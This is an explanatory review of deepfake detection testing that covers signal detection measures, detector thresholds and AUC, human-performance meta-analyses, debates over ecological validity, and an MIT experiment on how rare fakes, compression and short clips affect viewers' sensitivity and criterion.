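# Testing how well people and software detect deepfakes under realistic viewing conditions

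## What detection tests measure

Synthetic media are images, audio and video that people make or alter with artificial intelligence (AI). A deepfake is synthetic media that could pass for a recording of a real person or event. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, date the word to 2017, when a Reddit user named u/deepfakes shared home-made videos on the site. The word combines "deep learning" and "fake". Common techniques include face swapping, lip-syncing (which redraws a speaker's mouth to fit new audio), voice conversion and generating faces of people who don't exist.

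A detector is software that scores how likely a file is to be synthetic. Detectors and human judges both look for artifacts, which are flaws that generation or later processing leaves in a file. People can also consider whether the person shown would plausibly say what they appear to say.

How well people and software detect deepfakes may depend on receiver conditions, meaning the state of the viewer, the device, the setting and the delivered file when somebody sees or hears the media. A fact-checker viewing the original file on a good monitor works under different conditions from a commuter half-watching a forwarded clip on a phone. The forwarded clip has probably lost detail, because platforms recompress files when users upload them. Ecological validity is how far a test's results hold in the situations the test is meant to inform.

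### The usual tests

In a typical experiment on people, an alert volunteer who knows that some items are fake looks at one item at a time, takes as long as needed, and answers "real" or "fake". About half of the items are fake. Somoray and colleagues reviewed 40 studies and found that the most common approach was to show one item at a time and ask directly whether it was real, though some researchers showed real and fake versions side by side and many used rating scales.

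*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed this format closely. In the first study, 2,203 undergraduates rated 200 faces, 100 of them fake, on a scale from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). The survey blocked answers for the first three seconds to prevent rushing. In the second study, 1,901 undergraduates rated 70 ten-second clips, half of them fake, at their own pace. The researchers chose clips with good sound and lighting and a single speaker who faced the camera, and they discarded generated faces with visible warping. These choices are sensible for isolating the ability to tell real from fake, but they also remove much of what people encounter while scrolling. The University of Florida (2026) cautioned in its news item on the work that controlled conditions may not capture the complexity of real online content.

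The standard test for detection software is a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled real and fake files on which every research team can run its detector. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, ran their company's product on nineteen benchmarks, including the long-used face-swap collections FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF and DFDC (the DeepFake Detection Challenge). In most benchmarks, the detector receives the files much as the collection's makers stored them. Files in circulation are rarely in that state because, as Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) point out in *REALIS*, people and platforms recompress, resize, colour-grade, watermark or screenshot them.

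If the real and fake images in a benchmark differ in subject matter or picture quality, a detector can score well by learning that difference without learning anything about synthesis. Miyachi and Uys cite GenImage, a collection of millions of images, where later analysis traced part of the results to differences in compression and resolution.

### Hits, false alarms and what lies behind them

Two rates describe a judge's performance on a real-or-fake test. The hit rate, H, is the share of fakes that the judge calls fake. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of real items that the judge calls fake. Engineers call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

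Psychologists interpret the pair with signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the theory and gives its formulas. The theory assumes that each item gives the viewer some impression of fakeness. Fakes give a stronger impression on average, but some real items seem more fake than some fakes. The viewer says "fake" whenever the impression passes a cutoff, so mistakes depend on both the overlap between real and fake items and where the viewer sets the cutoff. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart the two sets of impressions are. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the viewer requires before saying "fake".

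Both formulas use a function called z, which converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. z(p) is the point, counted in standard deviations from the middle, that has a share p of the curve below it. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d′ of 0 means the viewer cannot tell fakes from real items. A positive c means the viewer is reluctant to say "fake", and a negative c means the viewer says it readily.

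Suppose a viewer catches 73 of 100 fakes but also labels 28 of 100 real clips as fake. The viewer's d′ is z(0.73) − z(0.28) = 0.613 − (−0.583), or about 1.20, which indicates moderate skill. The viewer's c is −(0.613 − 0.583)/2 = −0.015, which indicates practically no bias toward answering "real" or "fake".

A second viewer catches 95 of 100 fakes but also calls 50 of 100 real clips fake. Both viewers get 145 of 200 answers right, so their accuracy is identical, but their sensitivity differs and their criterion differs a great deal, as the first two rows below show.

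| Judge | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First viewer (invented) | 0.73 | 0.28 | 72.5% | 1.20 | −0.02 |
| Second viewer (invented) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 72.5% | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| Undergraduates, still faces | 0.31 | 0.33 | 49% | −0.06 | 0.47 |
| FaceForensics detector, video clips | 0.83 | 0.86 | 49% | −0.13 | −1.02 |

The lower two rows come from experiments by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, which count "real" as the positive answer. The table converts their rates so that "fake" is the positive answer, and the d′ and c values follow from those rates. The students judging faces and the detector judging videos both scored 49%, and neither could tell real from fake. The accuracy figure doesn't show that the students judged most fakes to be real, while the detector labelled nearly everything fake. A newsroom that relied on the students' judgments would publish forgeries, while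 one that relied on the detector would throw away most of its genuine footage.

The distinction also matters when choosing a remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov write that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find colleagues reading the same X-ray differently, partly because, as it turned out, they were using different criteria. The remedy was to go through all the images with a low bar for suspicion and then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high bar, which didn't require anyone's eyesight to improve.

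Hit rates alone mislead in much the same way. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* compared super-recognisers, people with exceptional ability with faces, with two groups of ordinary viewers. The super-recognisers caught 41% of synthetic faces, against 31% and 30% for the other groups, but their average d′ was 0.024, so they were at about chance in telling synthetic faces from real ones. The ordinary viewers did worse than chance, with a d′ of about −0.5, meaning they tended to call real faces synthetic more often than they did synthetic ones.

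When a test has equal numbers of real and fake clips, an unbiased group should say "fake" about half the time, so the share of "fake" answers gives a quick check for bias. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), each participant judged 15 real and 15 manipulated clips. Hearing participants said "fake" on 49.1% of trials, and deaf and hard-of-hearing participants on 56.1%. The groups' accuracy also differed by 11.6 percentage points. Comparing accuracy alone would have mixed the difference in bias with the difference in ability to tell real clips from manipulated ones.

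d′ is free of bias only if both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the equal-width assumption is often doubtful. Researchers can check it with graded ratings, but not with yes-or-no answers. Short tests can also produce perfect scores, which make d′ hard to calculate. A viewer who catches all 15 fakes in a test has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of fakes, and does the same for false alarms and real items. This viewer's hit rate becomes 15.5/16, with a z of about 1.86. On tests this short, a single answer can noticeably change a viewer's d′.

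### Detector scores and thresholds

A detector gives each file a score, often between 0 and 1, and someone must set the threshold above which a file counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also mislabels more real files. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random fake higher than a random real item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Under the bell-curve assumptions, d′ converts directly into AUC, and the first viewer's d′ of 1.20 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.80.

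Researchers like the AUC because they can compute it without choosing a threshold. It is less helpful to anyone who wants to use the detector, because it includes performance at false-alarm rates that no platform could tolerate. If a service receives a million genuine uploads a day, a 10% false-alarm rate means it wrongly flags 100,000 of them. Many evaluations therefore also report the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, commonly 1%. This is the share of fakes the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of real items.

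The two figures can differ widely. If the first viewer's false-alarm rate is limited to 1%, the hit rate on the same bell curves drops from 73% to about 13%. Miyachi and Uys report an AUC of 0.822 for their video model on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that circulated on social media, but the model caught only 24% of the fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate. The low figure is easier to believe because they were testing their own company's product.

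A fixed false-alarm rate still comes from a test, where the labels are known and the evaluator can set the threshold afterwards. In use, files arrive without labels, so the operator has to choose a threshold beforehand on a different set of files and hope it works on the new ones. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) measured how much the results can depend on that earlier set. It tested twelve detectors, eleven of them published methods and one a new variant of a published method, on 9,115 real smartphone photos. Each detector's threshold was set at the equal error rate, where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real items it wrongly flags. This was done once on images from older generators (generative adversarial networks, or GANs) and once on a 2026 collection of modern AI images. One detector, UnivFD, flagged 0.2% of the smartphone photos with the threshold set on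 the older images and 39.1% with the threshold set on the newer ones.

At the threshold that produced the 0.2% figure, UnivFD caught essentially none of the modern fakes. Choosing a different threshold would not have made the detectors effective either. On the modern images the best AUC was 0.624, and at 1% false alarms no detector caught more than 3.8% of the fakes. von Stryk and Keuper used camera metadata and filtering to infer that the photos were genuine and did not verify each one, but a few mislabelled images could hardly explain a gap that large.

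The AUC is still useful. *VendorBench-100* (2026) compared 36 models and found that AUC correlated strongly (about 0.86) with a score for the decisions they made at their shipped thresholds. However, some models ranked files well but classified them poorly because those thresholds were badly chosen. The survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) therefore treats the choice of threshold as part of the evaluation. Even with a well-chosen threshold, the share of alarms that are correct depends on prevalence, the proportion of items that are fake.

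### What the human studies add up to

The largest summary of human performance is *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 137 results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Overall accuracy was 55.54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Medium | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.08% | 38.23–83.18% | 8 |
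| Video | 57.31% | 47.80–66.57% | 26 |
| Images | 53.16% | 42.12–64.64% | 18 |
| Text | 52.00% | 37.42–65.88% | 15 |
| All | 55.54% | 48.87–62.10% | 67 |

Every interval includes 50%, so Diel and colleagues conclude that people did not perform significantly above chance. They drew the same conclusion from the pooled d′ values. This does not establish that people were only guessing, because an interval from 49% to 62% is compatible with either no skill or a modest amount of it. The preprint's title, *As good as chance*, is therefore stronger than the results support. The media are also hard to rank. Audio has the highest figure, but that figure is based on eight results, and its interval runs from well below chance to very good.

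A newer meta-analysis found almost the same accuracy but concluded that it was above chance. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants and found 56.1% accuracy. They add that results varied widely between studies and that the practical value of such accuracy is doubtful.

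Their more useful finding is that people did better on real faces than on fake ones, as one would expect from viewers who are reluctant to say "fake". This reluctance may also explain an odd result from Diel and colleagues, who report an odds ratio of 0.64. They convert it to a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake and describe it as worse than chance. But viewers with a 39% hit rate can still have some ability to tell fake from real. If they called only 28% of real items fake, they would have some sensitivity (a d′ of about 0.3) and a high criterion for saying "fake".

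Training with feedback, help from AI and caricatures that exaggerate a fake's artifacts raised accuracy to 65.14%. Diel and colleagues analysed their data by medium and by such aids, but not by viewing time, screen, tiredness or the share of fakes. The underlying literature would have given them little data on those factors. Somoray and colleagues list the factors examined in their 40 studies, which include age, analytical thinking, political views, familiarity with the person shown, the quality of the fake, warnings and training, but not fatigue, screen size or prevalence. A few of the studies did not tell participants about the fakes and recorded whether anyone remarked on them. Detection rates in those studies ranged from 0% to 83.5%, which is too wide a range to support an average.

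The fakes are also old. Diel and colleagues ran their last search in October 2024, and the experiments that Somoray and colleagues reviewed drew heavily on collections such as FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF and DFDC. Celeb-DF and DFDC date from around 2020. Newer studies can also use old material. The 2026 experiments of Pehlivanoglu and colleagues used DFDC videos and faces from StyleGAN2, an earlier NVIDIA generator. Gushchin and colleagues left GANs out of their new image collection, partly because detectors caught images from two older GANs almost perfectly in preliminary runs.

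Newer generators probably affect human detection differently for still images and videos. The students' average AUC on StyleGAN2 faces was already 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so better fakes can hardly lower it unless they look more real than photographs. Their average on the DFDC videos was 0.67, so newer generators could still lower it.

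## Three views of what clean tests show

Most published accuracy figures for deepfake detection come from clean tests, in which people who expect fakes watch high-quality footage or software analyzes files that nobody has reposted. Some researchers think these tests make detection look easier than it is in ordinary use. Others think controlled tests are the right way to study detection, and note that they leave out help that is available in ordinary use. A third view is that detection rates are the wrong thing to measure in any setting, because the harm lies in what people come to believe and do. These views overlap, and some papers support more than one.

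### Clean tests overstate detection

Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024) argue in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes* that earlier studies probably overestimated how well a typical user detects fake video, because they usually gave viewers advantages that someone scrolling through a feed lacks. In ordinary browsing, fakes are rare, people are distracted, clips can be short and picture quality varies.

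On this view, ordinary use leaves viewers with less evidence and makes them less vigilant. Recompression blurs artifacts, and a viewer who scrolls on after two seconds misses any flaw that appears later. Having less evidence lowers sensitivity, while being less vigilant changes the criterion, because someone who rarely sees a fake and isn't looking for one needs a more obvious flaw before suspecting anything. Josephs and colleagues expect that such losses may add up when several conditions occur together. They also name conditions they did not test. Scrolling may disguise unnatural movement, text and banners clutter the screen, and people watching for their own reasons may not look for flaws.

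They put little weight on exact accuracy figures, which change with the technology and the type of fake. Their claim is about the direction of the error, so it doesn't depend on any one generation of deepfakes. The claim is much weaker for fakes that people cannot detect even in good conditions, because people are then already guessing and ordinary use can hardly make them less accurate.

Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *As Good As A Coin Toss*. Working at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, they designed a survey to resemble an online platform. Participants did worse on video and audio than those in most earlier studies. The researchers suspect the viewing conditions explain the gap, though they acknowledge that the studies differ too much for a detailed comparison. More convincing fakes could also explain it. The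 researchers still conclude that people's eyes and ears are no longer a useful defence against deepfakes.

Software doesn't get bored or distracted, so the case against testing it on clean benchmarks is about the evidence in the video file. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, a benchmark of reposted video, argue that everyday footage misleads detectors in two opposite ways. Platforms' compression removes the faint traces that many detectors rely on, so fakes pass as real. Ordinary cameras also refocus repeatedly, skew fast-moving objects and add grain in low light. These flaws can look like signs of synthesis, so detectors flag real videos as fake. Detectors trained on clean benchmarks score above 97% on them, but Liu and colleagues attribute part of that success to shortcuts, such as differences in frame rate between real and generated videos.

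### Controlled tests are the right instrument

Psychologists were arguing about artificial experiments long before deepfakes existed. Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) answers critics who dismiss a study because its setting is artificial or its participants are unrepresentative. It argues that experimenters often don't need external validity, the extent to which results hold outside the setting that produced them, because they aren't trying to predict everyday behaviour. They may want to know whether something can happen, however rarely, or to test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory. They may also want to show how strong an effect is by producing it in conditions that should prevent it, or to create conditions that have no everyday counterpart.

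Deepfake researchers have similar reasons for running artificial tests. An experiment with sharp clips and unlimited time can show whether people can spot a given kind of fake at all. If viewers recognise face swaps by how the face moves, they should fail to recognise them when the video is frozen, and an experimenter can test this regardless of how often people encounter frozen deepfakes. Comparing the same clip before and after twenty rounds of compression is a good way to learn what compression does, even though few people outside a laboratory watch both versions.

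Mook adds that an artificial setting can strengthen a generalisation. The undergraduates tested by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues could not tell generated faces from photographs, although they saw the pictures clearly and knew that some were fake. They would be unlikely to do better while glancing at a phone on a bus. A failure in favourable conditions is therefore stronger evidence about ordinary use than a success is, provided that ordinary use offers no extra help.

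In *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, Banaji and Crowder (1989) defend laboratory research by imagining critics who urge early chemists to abandon test tubes as unnatural and study how sauces curdle, armour rusts and gunpowder burns. They argue that other sciences would have been paralysed without their artificial methods, and ask the reader to imagine astronomy with only the naked eye.

Controlled tests make it possible to separate causes. If a commuter misses a fake, the reason could be the small screen, the reposted file, the noise of the train or the lack of any warning, and each calls for a different remedy. The researchers who criticise clean tests also use controls for this reason. Josephs and colleagues say they designed their viewing conditions to isolate common features of browsing, not to reproduce browsing perfectly. Liu and colleagues repeatedly re-encoded the same videos,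 so any change in a detector's scores had to come from the re-encoding.

Ordinary use can also make deepfakes easier to detect. A post arrives with a source, a caption and comments. It often has sound, and Cooke and colleagues found that people judged the same videos more accurately with sound than without. The clips in Josephs and colleagues' experiments were silent. Other viewers can help too. In the same experiments, the majority verdict on each clip held up better than individual judgments, except when the picture was degraded. Liu and colleagues propose training detectors on video that platforms have re-encoded, which might recover some of the lost performance. A lone viewer judging a silent clip, or a detector trained only on clean files, could therefore do worse in a test than people and software do in practice.

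However, Cooke and colleagues note that text, comments and source information may hinder viewers as well as help them. Admiring comments, for example, can make a forgery look credible. Mook's defence applies to an experiment on how people detect face swaps, but not to a press release that presents the result as the share of deepfakes the public will catch. Anyone who makes that claim is generalising from the experiment and has to justify doing so.

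### Detection is the wrong outcome

Someone who uses a video to deceive people usually wants them to accept a claim, change their vote or send money. Viewers may mistake a fake for a real recording and still disbelieve what the speaker says. They may also notice that a video is fake but believe its message because it fits what they already think. If deception is defined by what people come to believe and do, a detection rate measures only one possible step towards it.

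In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) separately measured how credible viewers found a message, what they learned from it, and whether they thought someone had digitally altered the video. They define credibility as a person's judgment of whether the content of a message is true. Deepfake artifacts made the message less credible but left learning largely unaffected, which a detection rate alone would not have shown.

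They also suggest why belief and detection might diverge. People online have much to look at and little attention to spare, so they judge credibility by quick cues, including the source's reputation, a post's popularity and how easily they can take in the content. A viewer might therefore trust a flawed video less without asking whether it is fake. A popular post might also persuade someone who would have spotted the forgery if a researcher had asked whether the video was real.

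The strong form of this view goes further than Wegmann and colleagues, who don't reject detection studies. It also doesn't suit every case. Fact-checkers have to decide whether footage is genuine, so for them the detection rate is close to the outcome that matters. Belief is also too narrow a measure for fake sexual images of real people, which can humiliate the person shown even when every viewer knows they are fake.

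### What "ecological validity" means

Critics of clean tests often say that the tests lack ecological validity. The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced this term in the mid-twentieth century with a much narrower meaning. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) explains that he meant the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the thing in the world that the cue indicates. Suppose viewers treat odd blinking as a sign of a fake. Its ecological validity, in Brunswik's sense, is how strongly it correlates with fakeness across the videos those viewers encounter. This correlation would fall if newer generators produced natural blinking.

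Brunswik had a separate term, representative design, for experiments that sample situations as well as people. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, explains the rule that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. Psychologists applied the rule to their participants and ignored it for everything else, which Brunswik called a double standard. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe how Brunswik applied representative design. Over four weeks, an experimenter periodically accompanied a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The 180 situations formed a sample of her surroundings, so the results could support conclusions about how well she judged size in daily life.

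Most experimenters instead vary one or a few factors and hold the rest constant or let them vary at random, which Dhami and colleagues call systematic design. Brunswik objected that this breaks up combinations that occur naturally and can create others that never occur. For example, a deepfake experiment that gave equal weight to every pairing of screen size and compression level would ignore how often people encounter each pairing.

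Some deepfake studies recruit thousands of participants but show them fakes from only one collection or generator. The large sample gives a precise average for those fakes, but it can't justify a conclusion about deepfakes in general.

Hammond describes two objections to Brunswik's programme. One is that researchers cannot sample situations, or at least not easily. Hammond expected simulation to weaken this objection, and online video is well suited to simulation because researchers can build an imitation feed for the phones people already use. The other objection, which resembles Mook's argument, is that experimenters only want to know what happens in the conditions they have chosen. Hammond saw an impasse over this second objection and asked authors and editors to make their positions clear.

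Meanwhile, "ecological validity" came to mean how closely an experiment resembles everyday life, or how well its results apply there. Hammond considered this a corruption of the term. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits the newer meaning to the psychologist Martin Orne and accepts both, arguing that the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment. For example, a deepfake test whose fakes all blink oddly will mislead if the fakes in circulation blink normally. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) also accepts that terms evolve, but it warns against treating ecological validity as a box to tick in one's own work or using it to attack other people's.

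Holleman and colleagues object more to the vagueness that came with the change of meaning than to the change itself. They argue that researchers seldom define the term and judge experiments by how natural or complex they seem, which depends on who is judging. They compare this with an 1899 dispute over Edward Thorndike's experiments on cats in puzzle boxes. Wesley Mills complained that caged cats could not act naturally, and Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without saying what was wrong with them. Holleman and colleagues endorse Hammond's remark that there is no such thing as a "real world", and ask researchers to specify the context they mean. In their own field, the study of how people attend to one another, they would rather read about cake-baking attention and waiting-room attention than about "real-world" attention.

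Engineers use the term "ecological validity" just as loosely. Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025), in *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*, examined 118 publications of the engineering society IEEE that had the term in their title or abstract. In 44 of them the term never appeared in the body of the text, and another 37 used it without defining it. They recommend "mundane realism" for experimental conditions that resemble everyday ones and "external validity" for results that hold in another context. A deepfake study that convincingly imitates TikTok has mundane realism, but its results may not hold for people using TikTok. Pinson and colleagues point out that proving they do would require data from outside the laboratory, which researchers often cannot get.

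A claim that a test is realistic therefore has to name a population, a device and a setting. Unlimited time with a large monitor is realistic for a forensic examiner but not for teenagers scrolling in bed. A test in which half the items are fake is unlike most feeds, but it could resemble a moderator's queue made up entirely of items users have reported. Silent clips suit feeds that start muted but not news broadcasts. A test can also be realistic in some respects and artificial in others. *Assessing the degree of ecological validity of your study* offers a tool for describing how realistic each component of a study is, including the sample, the stimuli and the measures.

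### Where the views disagree

Fakes are rarer in most feeds than in most experiments. Researchers disagree about whether rarity makes people worse at telling fakes from real items or only more reluctant to say "fake".

It is unclear how long people need to notice an artifact, or how long they can keep looking for one before they tire. Someone scrolling late at night sees less of each clip and may be tired, but can also replay a clip that seems wrong. Small screens hide detail, although people hold phones closer than they sit to monitors. Cooke and colleagues suspect that phones also make detection harder because earlier research found that people put less mental effort into what they view on smartphones.

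Recompression removes some evidence from a file. It is less clear how much people and detectors depend on that evidence, and whether better training can make detectors work without it.

Anyone choosing a detector also needs to know whether benchmark results transfer to everyday footage. Even if every detector scored lower on that footage, a clean benchmark would still be a good guide to which one to buy, as long as their ranking stayed the same.

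Whether a test measures detection or belief affects all the other points. Detection would be an adequate substitute for belief if people nearly always discounted the fakes they noticed and believed the ones they missed. If detection and belief are only weakly linked, even a perfectly realistic detection test won't show how many people a deepfake deceives.

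## Rare fakes and ordinary browsing

The most direct evidence that ordinary browsing makes deepfakes harder to catch comes from an experiment by Josephs and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They changed one feature of a standard detection test at a time and measured how many more fakes people missed. Every change increased the misses, and making fakes rare increased them the most. Another large set of experiments appears to contradict the finding about rarity.

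### The MIT experiment

The clips came from a 2019 preview version of DFDC. Each showed one person's face for 12 seconds, without sound, at 360 by 360 pixels. The researchers chose 300 real clips and one deepfake made from each. They discarded fakes that failed badly, for example by briefly revealing the real face underneath, because nobody would plausibly share them. They also discarded any fake that looked indistinguishable from the original.

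In the baseline condition, participants judged 100 clips, half of them fake, with no time limit, and received feedback after every answer. Each of the other four conditions changed one thing:

- **Rare fakes.** Only 20% of the clips were fake.
- **Short clips.** The video disappeared after two seconds.
- **Heavy compression.** The researchers compressed the clips at a quality setting of 40, on a scale where 18 looks lossless and 23 to 28 is acceptable. The result was blurred and jagged.
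- **Divided attention.** Nine digits appeared on the video, one every 0.45 seconds, and participants had to count the odd ones while judging the face. This was hard enough that the researchers cut the session to 50 clips.

The paper reports 180 participants per condition, but the number who judged ordinary deepfakes was probably nearer 90. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests match two groups of about that size, and the whole study had only 913 participants, even though it also ran a second version of every condition.

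| Condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.3% | 28.1% | 1.29 | −0.01 | 84% |
| Rare fakes (20%) | 54.8% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 | 82% |
| Two-second clips | 65.3% | 28% | 1.04 | 0.11 | 82% |
| Heavy compression | 65.5% | 40% | 0.67 | −0.08 | 72% |
| Digit counting | 67.4% | 31% | 1.03 | 0.03 | 80% |

The d′ for heavy compression is calculated from that row's hit and false-alarm rates, because the paper's printed value of 4.57 would mean almost perfect detection and must be a misprint. The other d′ values are averages of individual scores, which come out slightly higher than values calculated from average rates. The baseline d′ calculated from average rates is 1.20, so heavy compression removed nearly half of people's sensitivity.

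Compression was the only condition that made real clips look much more suspicious, raising the false alarm rate from 28% to 40%. Participants mistook some of the compression damage for signs of forgery.

Short clips and digit counting lowered sensitivity by smaller and roughly equal amounts. Short clips also made people somewhat more reluctant to answer "fake". The two-second limit mostly prevented a longer look at the difficult clips, since the median answer at baseline took only 2.8 seconds. The digit task is harder to interpret because the digits appeared on the video itself, so they may have drawn people's eyes away from the face as well as occupying their minds.

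Participants who saw few fakes caught only 55% of them, but they also wrongly flagged fewer real clips. Their sensitivity was not significantly different from baseline, but their criterion rose from about zero to 0.48, meaning they wanted stronger evidence before answering "fake".

An accuracy score would have hidden this. With 20% fakes, those rates give about 78% correct answers, compared with 73% at baseline, so the group that missed far more fakes scores higher. Its score is still below the 80% someone would get by answering "real" every time.

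Only compression made the majority verdicts much worse, as the last column shows. The paper's effect size for divided attention (Cohen's h of 0.01) doesn't match its own percentages. A fall from 84% to 80% gives an h of about 0.10, which is still small.

This is probably because a majority vote cancels out mistakes that people make separately. Other viewers can outvote one who loses concentration, but compression removes the same detail for everyone. The 82% for rare fakes is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report accuracy separately for real and fake clips. If about 80% of the clips in that calculation were real, a crowd that called everything real would have done nearly as well.

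### How reluctant a viewer should be

Were the participants wrong to become more reluctant when fakes were rare? Suppose that a judge only wants to give as many correct answers as possible. The judge should answer "fake" whenever the clip is more likely to be fake than real, considering both how it looks and how common fakes are. If p is the share of fakes and x is the strength of the impression of fakeness, that means answering "fake" when

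p × f(x | fake) > (1 − p) × f(x | real)

Here f is the height of the bell curve for fake or real items at x. If x is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and both have a standard deviation of 1, their centres lie at +d′/2 and −d′/2. The ratio of their heights at x is then e raised to the power d′x. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the cutoff:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

When half the items are fake, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff is in the middle. With p = 0.2 and the baseline d′ of 1.29, c is 1.386/1.29, or 1.07. The table shows the results for a judge with that sensitivity as fakes become rarer.

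| Share of fakes | Best c for accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 74% | 26% |
| 20% | 1.07 | 33% | 4% |
| 1% | 3.56 | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 5.35 | about 1 in 800,000 | practically zero |

At 20% fakes, the MIT participants shifted their criterion less than half as far as this rule implies, so they caught 55% of the fakes instead of the 33% the rule predicts. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, note that healthy people often set their criterion between neutral and optimal. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports the same pattern in every condition tested.

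Since d′ is in the denominator, rarity should matter much less when the evidence is strong. This can be checked against the second version of the MIT experiment, in which other participants saw each fake as a "caricature", with software exaggerating the artifacts until the face rippled and warped. When 20% of the clips were fake, their d′ was 3.85, for which the rule gives a c of 0.36 and a hit rate of 94%. They caught 94.9% of the fakes, almost exactly what people caught when half the clips were caricatures, which suggests that rarity mainly makes viewers miss the fakes they are unsure about.

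When one item in 1,000 is fake, a judge who follows the rule never answers "fake" and is right 99.9% of the time. That proportion of fakes may be closer to an ordinary feed's than either setting in the MIT experiment. Groh and colleagues cite estimates that false news of all kinds makes up only a fraction of a percent of news.

Judged by accuracy, people who miss rare deepfakes are doing nothing wrong. In a feed with one fake per 1,000 clips, someone who kept the baseline participants' hit and false-alarm rates would be right about only one in 380 of the clips they called fake. Software has the same problem. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real items. When 1% of items are fake, only about 48% of the items it flags are fake.

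But accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they usually aren't. Locke and Robinson's more general formula in effect multiplies (1 − p)/p by the harm of a false alarm and divides it by the harm of a miss. Suppose that believing a fake is 100 times as bad as doubting a real clip. At one fake in 1,000, the best c falls from 5.35 to 1.78, and the judge catches about 13% of fakes while flagging under 1% of real clips. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the judge should behave as if half the clips were fake. By the same arithmetic, the MIT participants acted as though a miss were slightly more than twice as bad as a false alarm, although people who adjust too little would produce the same result.

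Missing a fake does little harm to someone half-watching celebrity clips, but a parent fooled by a video of their child begging for money could lose thousands. Fakes are presumably also more common among such messages than in a feed as a whole. Both are reasons for a lower cutoff for calling a video fake. Viewers can also do more than answer "real" or "fake". The parent can phone the child, which takes so little effort that it is worth doing even when the video is probably genuine.

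The accuracy rule can suit one viewer and still be bad for everyone else. If all users followed it, none would ever report deepfakes, and a platform that relied on user reports would never find out about them. Missing rare fakes is reasonable for most of what people scroll past. It becomes a serious error when a lot depends on the clip, and the viewer has to recognize such a clip in time.

### An experiment where rarity worked the other way

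Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) report an apparently contradictory result in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*. In five experiments with 2,215 participants in total, they found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately people told real speeches from fabricated ones.

Only one of the five experiments varied prevalence. Its 1,006 participants each judged 20 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, presented as transcripts, silent subtitled videos, audio clips or videos with sound. In the fabricated videos, software had altered the lip movements and generated the voice. One group saw 4 fabricated speeches and the other saw 16. The researchers didn't tell participants the proportion, and they gave no feedback until the end.

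The null result for overall accuracy reflects two changes that nearly cancel out. Compared with people who saw few fakes, people who saw many were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones, so they were less likely to call either kind of speech fake. In both studies, therefore, prevalence had little effect on people's ability to tell fake from real, but its effect on their criterion for answering "fake" differed. When fakes were rare, the criterion rose at MIT and fell in the political experiment.

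Differences in difficulty can't easily explain this, because Groh and colleagues' participants were correct about 74% of the time on videos with sound, almost the same as the MIT baseline.

Familiarity with the faces is a better candidate explanation, because the MIT clips showed strangers and the speeches came from presidents. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 participants rejected 28.24% of genuine clips of unfamiliar people but only 9.61% of those of familiar people. Viewers may well start out less suspicious of a president than of a stranger. However, this would explain only a difference in where the criterion starts, not why it then moves in opposite directions.

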